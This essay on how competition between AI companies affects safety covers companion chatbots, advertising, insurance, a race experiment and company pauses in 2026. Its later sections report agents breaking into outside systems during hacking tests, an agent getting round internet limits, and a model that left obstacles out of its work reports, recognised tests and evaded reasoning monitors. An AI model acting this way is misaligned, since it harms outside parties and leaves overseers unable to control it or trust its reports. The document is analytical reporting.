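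Reuters also reported, citing unnamed people who had worked at Meta, that Zuckerberg had earlier scolded managers for launching companion chatbots too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. These people did not say that he had approved the rules on children. Their account suggests how a company that wants more engaging products can weaken safety limits without anyone deciding to harm a child.

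Two weeks after the report, Meta said that it was training its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to discuss self-harm, suicide or eating disorders with them. It announced parental controls in October, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version. Character.AI, a start-up whose users talk to invented characters, had already stopped open-ended conversations for people under 18 in November 2025, after families sued over the deaths and injuries of children who had used it. The company lost some of its most devoted users as a result, so lawsuits and publicity can sometimes lead a company to give up part of its audience.

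In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, how they design and approve characters, and how they test for harm to children. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It began its previous social media study of this kind in December 2020 and took almost four years to produce a report, during which time YouTube extended Shorts from India to the rest of the world.

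### Advertising in chatbots

A chatbot company that charges a flat monthly fee earns nothing extra from a longer conversation and pays for the added compute. If it sells advertising, a longer conversation gives it more chances to show advertisements. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. It said that the advertisements would not influence answers, that it would not show them to people under 18, and that it did not "optimize for time spent in ChatGPT". In 2025 it had written that it did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

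Return visits are a better measure than time spent because people come back to useful tools, but they also come back to someone who always agrees with them. Anthropic used the launch to attract customers, promising in Super Bowl commercials that Claude would stay free of advertisements. It earns most of its money from businesses, so it gave up less revenue than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would have. In December 2025, Meta had started using people's conversations with its AI to choose the advertisements and posts they see on its other apps.

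### Two chatbots with different training goals

An example with invented numbers shows how a careful company can come under pressure to change its goal. Two free chatbots, A and B, have 10 million users each. Both companies train their chatbots on whether users say a week later that a conversation helped them. Each user spends 15 minutes a day with their chatbot, and 1% of users become harmfully dependent on it. Advertisers spend $1 billion a year on the two chatbots, in proportion to the time people spend with each.

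Company A then starts training on time spent. Its users now stay for 20 minutes a day, and 3% of them come to harm. Each month, 4% of Company B's users move to A, and 1% of A's users move to B. The table shows the position after a year, with revenue given as the annual rate at that point.

| Training goals | A's users | B's users | A's revenue | B's revenue | Users harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
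| Both on helpfulness | 10 million | 10 million | $500 million | $500 million | 200,000 |
| A on time, B on helpfulness | 12.8 million | 7.2 million | $701 million | $299 million | 455,000 |
| A on time, B on an equal mix | 11.5 million | 8.5 million | $607 million | $393 million | 515,000 |
| Both on time | 10 million | 10 million | $500 million | $500 million | 600,000 |

If B keeps its goal, it loses 40% of its revenue. Copying A completely would recover all of that loss. B could also add time spent as a second reward signal with equal weight, which would recover $94 million. In this example, that puts the time its users spend, its monthly losses to A and its rate of harm halfway between the two extremes. B can make the change in small steps that each look like a minor adjustment, without wanting to harm anyone.

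Once both companies train their systems on time spent, they earn what they did at the start, but three times as many people come to harm. Both would therefore lose nothing by accepting a common rule against such training. This result depends on the advertising budget being fixed. If advertisers paid the old price for every extra minute, each company would earn $667 million when both trained on time spent, and neither would want the rule.

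### What users want, and whether trust pays

In the example, extra time is a gain for the company and a risk for the user, but many people stay longer because they enjoy the product. A feed that shows them better videos will also increase the time they spend. Companies can fairly say they are giving people what they choose.

Two studies by economists suggest that people value much of the time they spend on social media, but not all of it. In a 2022 study, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid about 2,000 Americans to reduce their phone use or let them set limits on it. From the responses, they estimated that self-control problems caused 31% of social-media use. In the other study, Leonardo Bursztyn and his colleagues asked more than 1,000 American students in 2023 what payment they would accept to leave an app for four weeks. On average, they wanted $59 to leave TikTok while everyone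 else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for all students, including themselves, to leave it. Many of them used the app because others did, so their use was poor evidence that they were glad it existed.

Another objection is that companies earn more from lasting trust than from a few extra minutes of use. There is some evidence for this even at Facebook. According to The Washington Post, the company reduced the points for an angry emoji to zero in September 2020, after which people saw less misinformation and violence and used Facebook just as much. Meta's analysts also described a long experiment in which people who received far fewer notifications visited less at first, but more after about a year. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. When it retired GPT-4o from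 ChatGPT in February 2026, it said only 0.1% of users still chose that model each day, so the people who had protested were probably a small minority.

Losing users' trust can push a company to correct a bad training goal only if users can tell that the product has harmed them. They can tell when a feed fills with violence, but in the flattery experiments people trusted the chatbot more when it misled them about themselves. The pressure also depends on how a company earns money. In the example, B would need 57% of all users to match A's advertising revenue, because each of its users spends less time on the product. If both companies charged the same subscription, B would need only half.

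## When competition makes products safer and when it does not

Competition pushes companies to fix faults that customers can see. An airline whose chatbot keeps inventing refund rules can switch to another company's model within weeks. If only one company sold such models, the airline would have to accept the errors or do without a chatbot.

Business buyers also ask for assurances before they sign. In spring 2023 Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools from its devices after engineers pasted confidential code into ChatGPT. Fears like Samsung's gave OpenAI a commercial reason to offer more protection. That August it launched a version of ChatGPT for businesses, with a promise not to train on their data and an outside audit of its security.

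Courts can make a company pay for its chatbot's mistakes. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The award was only about C$800, but the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own words, so other companies could expect to pay for similar mistakes. Investors can impose larger losses, as they did when Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after Bard's mistake.

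Unlike a monopolist, a company in a competitive market has rivals with the skill to find faults in its products and a reason to publish them. Since 2014 Google's Project Zero has searched other companies' software for security flaws, and it usually publishes them after 90 days, even if the maker has not fixed them. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic reported that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI reported that Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

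### Harm that customers do not punish

When a product harms people who didn't buy it, they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere. The product's customers can, but they may not notice the harm and have little reason to leave.

Customers and managers also learn little from experience when disasters are rare or harm is delayed. If careless work creates a 1% chance of disaster each year, a careless manager has about a 95% chance of seeing nothing go wrong in five years. That manager may well collect a bonus for speed and move on before any disaster happens.

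Some harm is hard to trace to a company. A fraudster may use three companies' models and edit the results, and someone whom a chatbot flattered into quitting a job may never blame the chatbot. When nobody can identify the company responsible, a court can't order it to pay damages and a newspaper can't expose it.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sorts accidents by who suffers and how large the loss is. These are some of the examples:

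| | Customers suffer | Outsiders suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a chatbot's faulty advice | A model reproduces someone's copyrighted work |
| Over $100 million, and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a major platform and systems shut down | A model under test copies itself to other machines and commits serious cybercrimes |

Market rewards do the most to make products safer in the top left of the table and the least in the bottom right. The table's last example was hypothetical in 2025, but in 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems. Customers could not have avoided that model by choosing another supplier, because OpenAI was not yet selling it.

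Even where customers are the victims, economists disagree about whether more competition helps. In the research Trout reviews, companies with very similar products may compete so hard on safety that they spend more on it than it is worth. If customers cannot judge safety, companies tend to spend too little on it.

### Safety work along a supply chain

Most businesses that use AI rent a model and build a product on it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* uses the example of a supplier that provides a model to several competing travel agencies. If an agency's chatbot gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, the agency loses customers or pays a fine, but the supplier pays nothing directly. Both the supplier and the agencies can reduce the number of accidents by collecting more data for safety training.

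The supplier decides first how much of this work to do. Each agency then bargains over its fee, adds its own safety training and competes for customers. Suppose an agency's accident costs per sale are b/x^β, where x is the amount of safety data behind its chatbot and β measures how quickly more data helps. Each unit of data costs λ. If A is the profit the agency gains when its cost per sale falls by one unit, it chooses x to minimise Ab/x^β + λx, which gives

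x = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Competition gives companies a reason to spend more on safety. A company with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can take customers from its rivals. It counts all the profit from those customers as a gain, although part of that profit is lost by its rivals. It therefore spends more on safety than would maximise the companies' combined profit.

If β is 1 and the agencies' services are halfway between unrelated and identical, the formulas give 100 units of safety data for each of two competing agencies.

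| Number of agencies | What each uses when competing | What would maximise joint profit | What would be best for agencies and customers together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 4 | 87 | 62 | 93 |
| 8 | 72 | 39 | 71 |

Competition always raises spending above the level that is best for the agencies as a group. But each agency does less safety work as their number grows, because it has fewer sales to protect. The last column includes customers' gains from cheaper and more plentiful services but excludes any accident harm the agencies do not pay for, so its target may be too low.

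The supplier's incentives are weaker because its safety work benefits every agency, but it receives only part of that benefit through its fees. Suppose it charges a flat fee that captures half of the benefit, and each agency's benefit is proportional to the square root of the amount of data the supplier collects. As long as the agencies also do some safety work, the supplier collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise everyone's combined profit. The agencies make up the difference, each paying for work that the supplier could have done once for all of them. With enough agencies, the supplier earns so much from safety work that it does all of it.

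Extending the model to several suppliers lowers fees but leaves safety spending unchanged. A competing offer helps an agency negotiate a lower fee, but it does not change how much the agency would lose in an accident. In this model, competition between companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic would make AI cheaper without making it safer or more dangerous. Agencies that used a free open-weight model would generally have less safety work behind their chatbots, because they would not be paying a supplier to do more.

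The model leaves out catastrophes and release deadlines, and in it safety training never delays a product or makes it less useful. It is therefore a good argument that competition encourages care over ordinary mistakes that a business has to pay for, but it does not cover whether two suppliers would rush their testing to beat each other.

### What an insurer can change

A company cannot lose more than it is worth, however much damage it does. Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $100 billion of damage, and a safety programme costing $500 million a year would remove the risk. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, so the programme is worth its price to society. But the company's own expected loss is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so the programme would cost the company more than it saves the company.

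If the company were insured for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be about $1 billion a year. The programme would then save it $500 million, if the insurer could check the work and lower the premium. The company has no reason to buy such insurance voluntarily, because most of it would cover damages the company would never pay. Google is worth far more than $10 billion, so it would face this problem only with much larger disasters.

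An insurer can also pay for research that no single company would fund. Suppose safety research costs $100 million and would prevent $300 million of losses across an industry. A monopolist would pay for it. With five equal companies, each would save only $60 million, so none would do the research alone. An insurer that covered all five would save the full $300 million. Trout gives the real example of car insurers, which jointly fund an institute that develops safety technology and rates how well cars protect people in crashes.

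According to research that Trout discusses, a company that mainly fears bankruptcy from lawsuits may take more care than the law intends, while one that mainly fears bankruptcy from poor sales takes less. An AI company that owes billions for compute and faces a rival's upcoming launch probably fits the second description.

Insurance does less to change the race itself. If a premium equals only the damage that a company can expect to pay for, the company faces the same choice between speed and care as it would without insurance. Insurers also compete with each other, and they may set premiums too low in order to win customers. They may also refuse to cover the risk at all. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude harm caused by AI from their policies.

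Trout therefore favours having one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its policyholders, cover a few leading developers for catastrophes. Trout works for a company that insures AI, although that company did not fund the paper. The case for insurance is weakest for the disasters that matter most here, because insurers have no record of past losses to use in pricing them.

### A race game with 338 players

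*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave in a race instead of assuming it. The researchers recruited 471 people online in 2024 and 2025, and their main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. Each player acted as a company racing against one other. In every round both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. They also earned points in each round:

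| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize. A player who won or tied then risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. This risk rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

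Under these rules, a player can gain a lot by choosing Unsafe just once. In a nine-round race, the average length, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other does not respond, the first player wins the whole prize. That player's expected payoff is about 103 points if the maximum risk is 60%, and 99 if it is 90%.

That may be why the level of risk made so little difference. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that players would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction.

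In a later, exploratory analysis, a rival's behaviour mattered more. When the rival had just chosen Unsafe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high, enough to raise a 50% chance to 70%. But part of this increase probably reflects differences between pairs. For a player who had just chosen Safe, a rival's Unsafe choice multiplied the odds by 1.8 in the fullest version of that analysis. The figure fell to 1.3 in another analysis, which allowed for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others overall, and an effect that small could be due to chance.

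The claim in the title holds for only some of the decisions. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, the odds that a player chose Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind, and even this result depends on how the researchers set up the analysis. But the estimates suggest that players who had chosen Unsafe were slightly more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead.

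The experiment cannot show that competition made anyone less careful, because it had no comparison group of players without a rival. Players also knew exactly what their rival had just chosen, while AI companies can only guess how long a rival has tested its next model. The most useful result for companies is that players tended to copy a rival's haste, which fits the reports that Google changed its reviews after ChatGPT came out. But the players decided alone and for a few pounds, so their choices are weak evidence of how executives who answer to a board would act.

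### Evidence from scientists, garages and banks

Studies of other fields can directly compare more and less competitive conditions. *Race to the Bottom* (2025), by the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, comes closest to the problem of rushed testing. It examines structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, the Protein Data Bank. The database scores each structure by objective measures, such as how well it fits the experimental data. The scientist who publishes first gets most of the credit.

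Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how much attention its structure would attract. The most promising proteins drew more competing teams, which finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures. Because important proteins might be harder to work on, Hill and Stein also looked at scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first. Among them, the link between promise and poor quality was weaker. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of improving the poor structures at $1.5–8.8 billion since the database opened in 1971.

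This is good evidence that skilled people who care about their work will still rush it to be first. AI companies are similarly tempted to rush when they test a model. But other scientists can look up the quality of a protein structure and improve the structure later, whereas there is no agreed score for the safety of a model, and a serious accident may be impossible to undo. However, AI companies have paying customers who may reject a poor product.

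Competition also gives customers more of what they want, which is not always safety. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Victor Bennett and his co-authors analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 private garages in New York State. The law limited what garages could charge, so they could not attract drivers with lower prices. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people who breathed the exhaust had no say. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed.

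The study shows an association, and garages in busy areas may differ in other ways, but garages lose customers after failing their cars, which supports the explanation. Something similar could happen with a chatbot's safeguards. A filter against dangerous requests also blocks some harmless ones, so honest customers may prefer the company with the weakest filter. The study applies even more directly to private testers who compete for AI companies' business, since a company that wants a good result can choose the most lenient tester.

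Banking offers evidence that protected profits make a company cautious. Michael Keeley, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, studied large American banking companies in the 1970s and 1980s, when states were relaxing the rules that had protected banks from competition. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking* (1990), he estimated how well protected a bank's profits were by comparing its market value with the book value of its assets. Banks with better-protected profits held more capital against losses. They also paid less interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that depositors thought they were safer.

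For example, a bank might be able to make a gamble that earns $60 million half the time and bankrupts it otherwise, in which case deposit insurance repays its customers. If the bank's future profits are worth $100 million, the gamble costs it $20 million on average. If competition reduces those future profits to $20 million, the bank gains $20 million on average by gambling. Later economists questioned whether competition always makes banks riskier. John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló pointed out in 2005 that competition also lowers the interest borrowers pay, which makes them less likely to default.

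Keeley's protected banks could keep their profits by being cautious. An AI company also expects large future profits, but it loses them if it stands still while its rivals improve. The prospect of those profits can therefore make it fear both a disaster and a delay.

Trout also cites evidence from other industries. Airlines with lower profits had worse safety records. Judson Boomhower found that small oil and gas companies in Texas did less environmental damage after the state made it harder for them to escape their liabilities through bankruptcy. One study found that companies in less competitive industries spent more on controlling pollution, but later work contradicted this. Across these fields, the effect of competition depends largely on who bears the consequences of poor work and whether they can see that the work is poor.

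### One leader or several

If competition makes companies rush, having fewer companies might make products safer. A company with no close rival can spend an extra three months on tests without losing customers. Google held back its chatbot Meena in 2020, when no rival was pressing it to release one. In the Armstrong model, a company with a big enough lead chooses complete safety.

But a single leader has time to be careful, and nothing makes it use that time. In 2018 Facebook had no rival social network of similar size, yet it trained its feed to optimise a measure that promoted quarrels. If the only AI company makes a bad decision, customers have nowhere else to go, and no rival can test its models or hire a researcher who disagrees. A government that depends on that company may hesitate to punish it. If everyone uses the same model, a flaw in it affects them all at once.

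Companies also have more reason to rush now if they believe that only one of them will survive, because being second is then worth less. Mergers could produce a single leader without that final race, but the public would then have to trust whoever ran the merged company with a great deal of power.

Experts on AI risk worry about both outcomes about equally. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 of them in a three-round Delphi study between September and November 2025. In a Delphi study, participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts rated the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5 and estimated the chance that each would cause a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

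| | Competitive pressure | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Average severity | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe if current practices continue | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| Chance with practical, affordable precautions | 7% | 11% |

The differences in the first two rows are too small to mean anything. The last row suggests that the experts consider competitive pressure easier to reduce, although the researchers warn that risks with high initial ratings also have more room to fall. The chances cannot be added together because one catastrophe could count under several headings. For example, a race might lead to a cyberattack. The experts' definition of competitive pressure also included rivalry between states.

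In discussing their results, Saeri and colleagues make the same argument about incentives that is found in the formal models. Their percentages are less trustworthy than this argument, because each expert rated only risks in their own field, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. Specialists also tend to give higher chances of extreme events than skilled forecasters do. The study is not fully independent of the other evidence here, because Trout and one of the two researchers behind the race game are among its many co-authors.

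The choice between one company and several also matters less if every company has to complete the same tests before a release. Companies could still compete on price or accuracy, customers could still leave, and rivals could still look for each other's faults, but no company would gain customers by skipping the tests.

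## What happens when one company holds back

Anthropic and OpenAI both argue that a company that stops alone falls behind without making anyone much safer. Outsiders can partly check this claim, because several companies have held back a model or stopped part of their training since 2021. In most cases the company waited weeks rather than years, so its rivals had little time to respond.

### LaMDA and the first Claude

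In May 2021 Google announced LaMDA, a successor to its chatbot Meena, but did not release it to the public. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that two of the engineers behind it, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, had pressed for a release. Executives turned them down, at least once saying that LaMDA did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in 2021 and founded Character.AI.

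Google also had commercial reasons for caution. After ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that wrong answers could damage Google's reputation more than a start-up's. People trust a search engine to be right, so a chatbot that invents facts endangers Google's search business.

The restraint ended after about 21 months, in February 2023, when Google announced Bard, which ran on a version of LaMDA. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, writes that the race caught Google unprepared, although it should have had a head start of years. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring Shazeer back. Google did recover. By December 2025, according to the newsletter *AI Roundup 147*, Gemini 3 was beating GPT-5 on important benchmarks, Google's app had 650 million monthly users, and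 this time Altman declared a "code red". A company without Google's profits might not have survived three years of catching up.

A lasting public benefit from one company holding back is hard to find. People still got chatbots from OpenAI and from Character.AI, which families later sued over children's deaths and injuries.

Anthropic's early restraint is less well documented. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and had chosen to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. Anthropic did not want to speed up the field by showing what such a model could do. It released Claude to customers in March 2023, when Claude was less far ahead of what the public already had.

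Anthropic postponed the public contest by seven or eight months at most, because OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how good that first Claude was, or whether it would have been as popular as ChatGPT, which now has 1.2 billion weekly users by OpenAI's count. Anthropic never became that popular with the general public, but it did well with businesses. In October 2026, 44.8% of the firms using Ramp's payment cards paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026).

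### Agents that got out of their tests

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself. In 2026, agents at four companies broke into other organisations' computers during tests of their hacking ability. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the disclosures:

| Disclosed | Company | Outside systems the agents entered | Circumstances |
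|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Hugging Face | Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
| 5 August | Meta | One company | An outside firm, Irregular, was running the test |
| 18 September | Google | Three companies, in May | Google disclosed this after questions from The Wall Street Journal |

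METR investigated the Hugging Face attack and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Anthropic and Meta blamed faulty settings for their own incidents. None of these explanations involves a rival's deadline, so the link between haste and the incidents is unproven.

It is still reasonable to suspect that haste played a part. Several companies made similar mistakes within a few months, and Anthropic's dated back to April, but no one at the company had noticed them. However, this kind of testing was new, and a company with no competitors could also have set it up badly. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a race to the bottom driven by commercial incentives can make AI's risks more acute, but he offered this as a general view, not as a finding about these tests.

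### The pauses of August and September

On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused some reinforcement learning on models it meant to release. In this stage, which follows pretraining, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. On 31 August Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

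Siegler compared that month to a motor race under a caution flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement to slow down. Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August and xAI released Grok 4.6 two days later. OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run.

OpenAI's August pause had no visible effect on its sales. The company said its annualised revenue grew by more than 70% in the third quarter, which included the pause. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reported that soon after Astra's release, it accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI that Ramp tracked, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. These figures are weak evidence about longer pauses, since customers in August and September were buying models that OpenAI had already trained.

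On 12 September Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Musk, Altman and Hassabis all endorsed the idea within nine hours, though Musk had stayed out of earlier calls of this kind (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg, however, implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

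Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay. The Standard had reported that the company was evaluating the model's safety while discussing whether to release it. Amodei had asked companies to improve their models more slowly, and selling a finished model is consistent with that. But a rival would have seen Anthropic call for restraint and then launch a product.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. By 25 September it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, where "inference" means running a trained model. Press Trust of India traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around limits on its internet access. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior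 Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had resumed training by 17 November, after cutting off the models' internet access.

### What OpenAI gained by withholding GPT-6.1

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

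OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.2 Astra in October but released it on 17 November, so customers got it between 17 and 47 days late. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says the new models are better at demanding tasks and produce less text, which lowers the cost. It also claims that 6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work. The delay probably did OpenAI little harm.

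The safety gain is less clear. In the system card, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI compares 6.2 with GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale. The two did about equally well on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But 6.2 was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work, a fault similar to the second one OpenAI had named in 6.1. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its written reasoning.

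The wait may still have been useful. The fairest comparison would be between 6.2 and the cancelled 6.1, which may have been much worse. OpenAI also released 6.2 with what it called its strongest safeguards yet. But a company can withhold a model because of a fault and, a few weeks later, release a successor that is worse in a similar respect than the model it already sells.

### Anthropic's six weeks

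On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* quotes him as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". He will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January.

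Anthropic is using the time mainly for security and alignment. It is moving more than 100 employees to this work, including senior technical leaders, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has also set up restricted groups of computers to make its most sensitive models harder to steal. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI now uncovers across the industry. The count doesn't distinguish serious flaws from minor ones.

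Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks is half of its lead. Six weeks is much less significant relative to Anthropic's own pace. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine its internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic worked at that speed for 46 weeks and stopped for six, it would still make about 1.8 times as much progress as in the earlier year (2 × 46/52).

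UA.News, citing the notes to the essay, reports that the company has continued smaller-scale research, which will make up for part of the delay.

The cost of a delay depends on whether it also pushes back the model's release. In the earlier example of a three-month delay, releasing the model only six weeks late would cost Anthropic $975 million, or 13% of the year's planned revenue. Anthropic could avoid that cost by spending six weeks less on the stages after pretraining, but then it would have less time to test the finished model. The public benefits fully from the delay only if Anthropic releases the model later too.

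Anthropic has also adopted a rule that when a newly trained model advances the frontier, staff must wait 14 days before using it for research on future models, except for work on safety. They can keep using the previous model in the meantime. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the old one supports as much research in 14 days as the new one would in 11.7, so Anthropic loses only 2.3 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the loss would be seven days. The rule therefore slows research only slightly at present, but the delay grows as recursive self-improvement gets stronger, which is when a company would most want to skip the wait. Amodei has asked Congress for a longer wait that would bind every company.

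Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a third step, a hold on general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse. If the hold lasts, it could cost Anthropic more than the delay in pretraining, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old. Opus 5.5 will be six months old on 22 March 2027. Freedom Bunker is not a strong source, and the Associated Press report that WPXI carried does not mention the hold.

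### What the rivals did

Google moved fastest that autumn. *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 18 November. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* reported that it was the fourth Gemini 4 model in roughly seven weeks and replaced Argon, the first of them. All four came after Hassabis endorsed slowing down. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, had also said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

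But the number of releases exaggerates Google's pace. Neon is a mid-tier model that Google sells partly on cost. It ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 61, and Artificial Analysis described its gain over Google's top model, Carbon, as small. Google had also needed to catch up. It shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro earlier in the year, and in August Siegler wondered whether internal politics or a lack of focus had set the company back, but he did not suggest that it had held back for safety.

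Google continued to launch models, including Neon, after OpenAI had paused training and shelved GPT-6.1. Neon came out twelve days before Anthropic announced its delay, so it cannot have been a response to that delay.

Meta and xAI have given less information about their plans. Zuckerberg has not said publicly how long Meta delayed its Muse model. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, warned against handing society over to AI after reports that Claude had solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematics problem. Musk endorsed Amodei's September essay but gave no schedule for slowing down xAI. His company SpaceX rents compute to Anthropic and could lose that customer if Anthropic cut its research sharply. The first reports of Anthropic's delay mention no matching step by Meta or xAI. OpenAI responded within hours by publishing its own proposal for limits on superintelligence.

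Rivals have copied some kinds of restraint. In September Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, and OpenAI made the same promise within the day. OpenAI and Google reserve their models' full hacking abilities for selected users. These measures cost money and annoy some customers, but a company that adopts them can keep training its next model at full speed.

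### Where customers' money went

On Sunday 29 November, developers using OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's. This was the first such day in 2026, according to Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026). Other measures give a different picture:

| Who was spending | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
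| Developers on OpenRouter | One week in September | OpenAI ahead of Anthropic for the first time in over two and a half years |
| Firms on Ramp | October | 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI |
| Developers on OpenRouter | Sunday 29 November | Google took 51.5% of spending on the two companies' models, Anthropic 48.5% |
| Businesses buying direct access to models | Menlo Ventures' latest estimate | 55% of spending went to Anthropic and 9% to Google |

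The Sunday figure cannot measure the effect of Anthropic's delay, because Amodei announced it the following Monday. Sunday is also a poor day for judging business customers. On Ramp, it accounted for 6.3% of a week's AI use in the third quarter, less than half of what it would be if use were spread evenly across the week. OpenRouter's customers can often switch models by changing one setting, while a large company may have built its software around Claude. Menlo Ventures' estimate covers more of those large companies, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic.

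The one-day figure is part of a longer shift, since Google had received only about a quarter of the two companies' combined OpenRouter revenue a month earlier. Neon costs 25% less than Opus 5.5, but OpenRouter's head of insights attributed Google's gain mainly to how well Gemini handles difficult programming, according to CFi.CN's *Gemini模型表现突出 谷歌AI支出反超Anthropic* (2026). TickerTrends, which estimates company sales, put the growth of Google's programming tool Antigravity at 21% a week after Neon's release, up from about 6%.

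Similarly, spending on Anthropic's models through Ramp fell 13% in September, after Astra came out, while total AI spending on Ramp was nearly flat. Customers who pay by use can evidently leave within weeks when a rival has a better product. This supports the companies' claim that waiting is expensive, at least when the delay is long enough to leave them with an inferior model.

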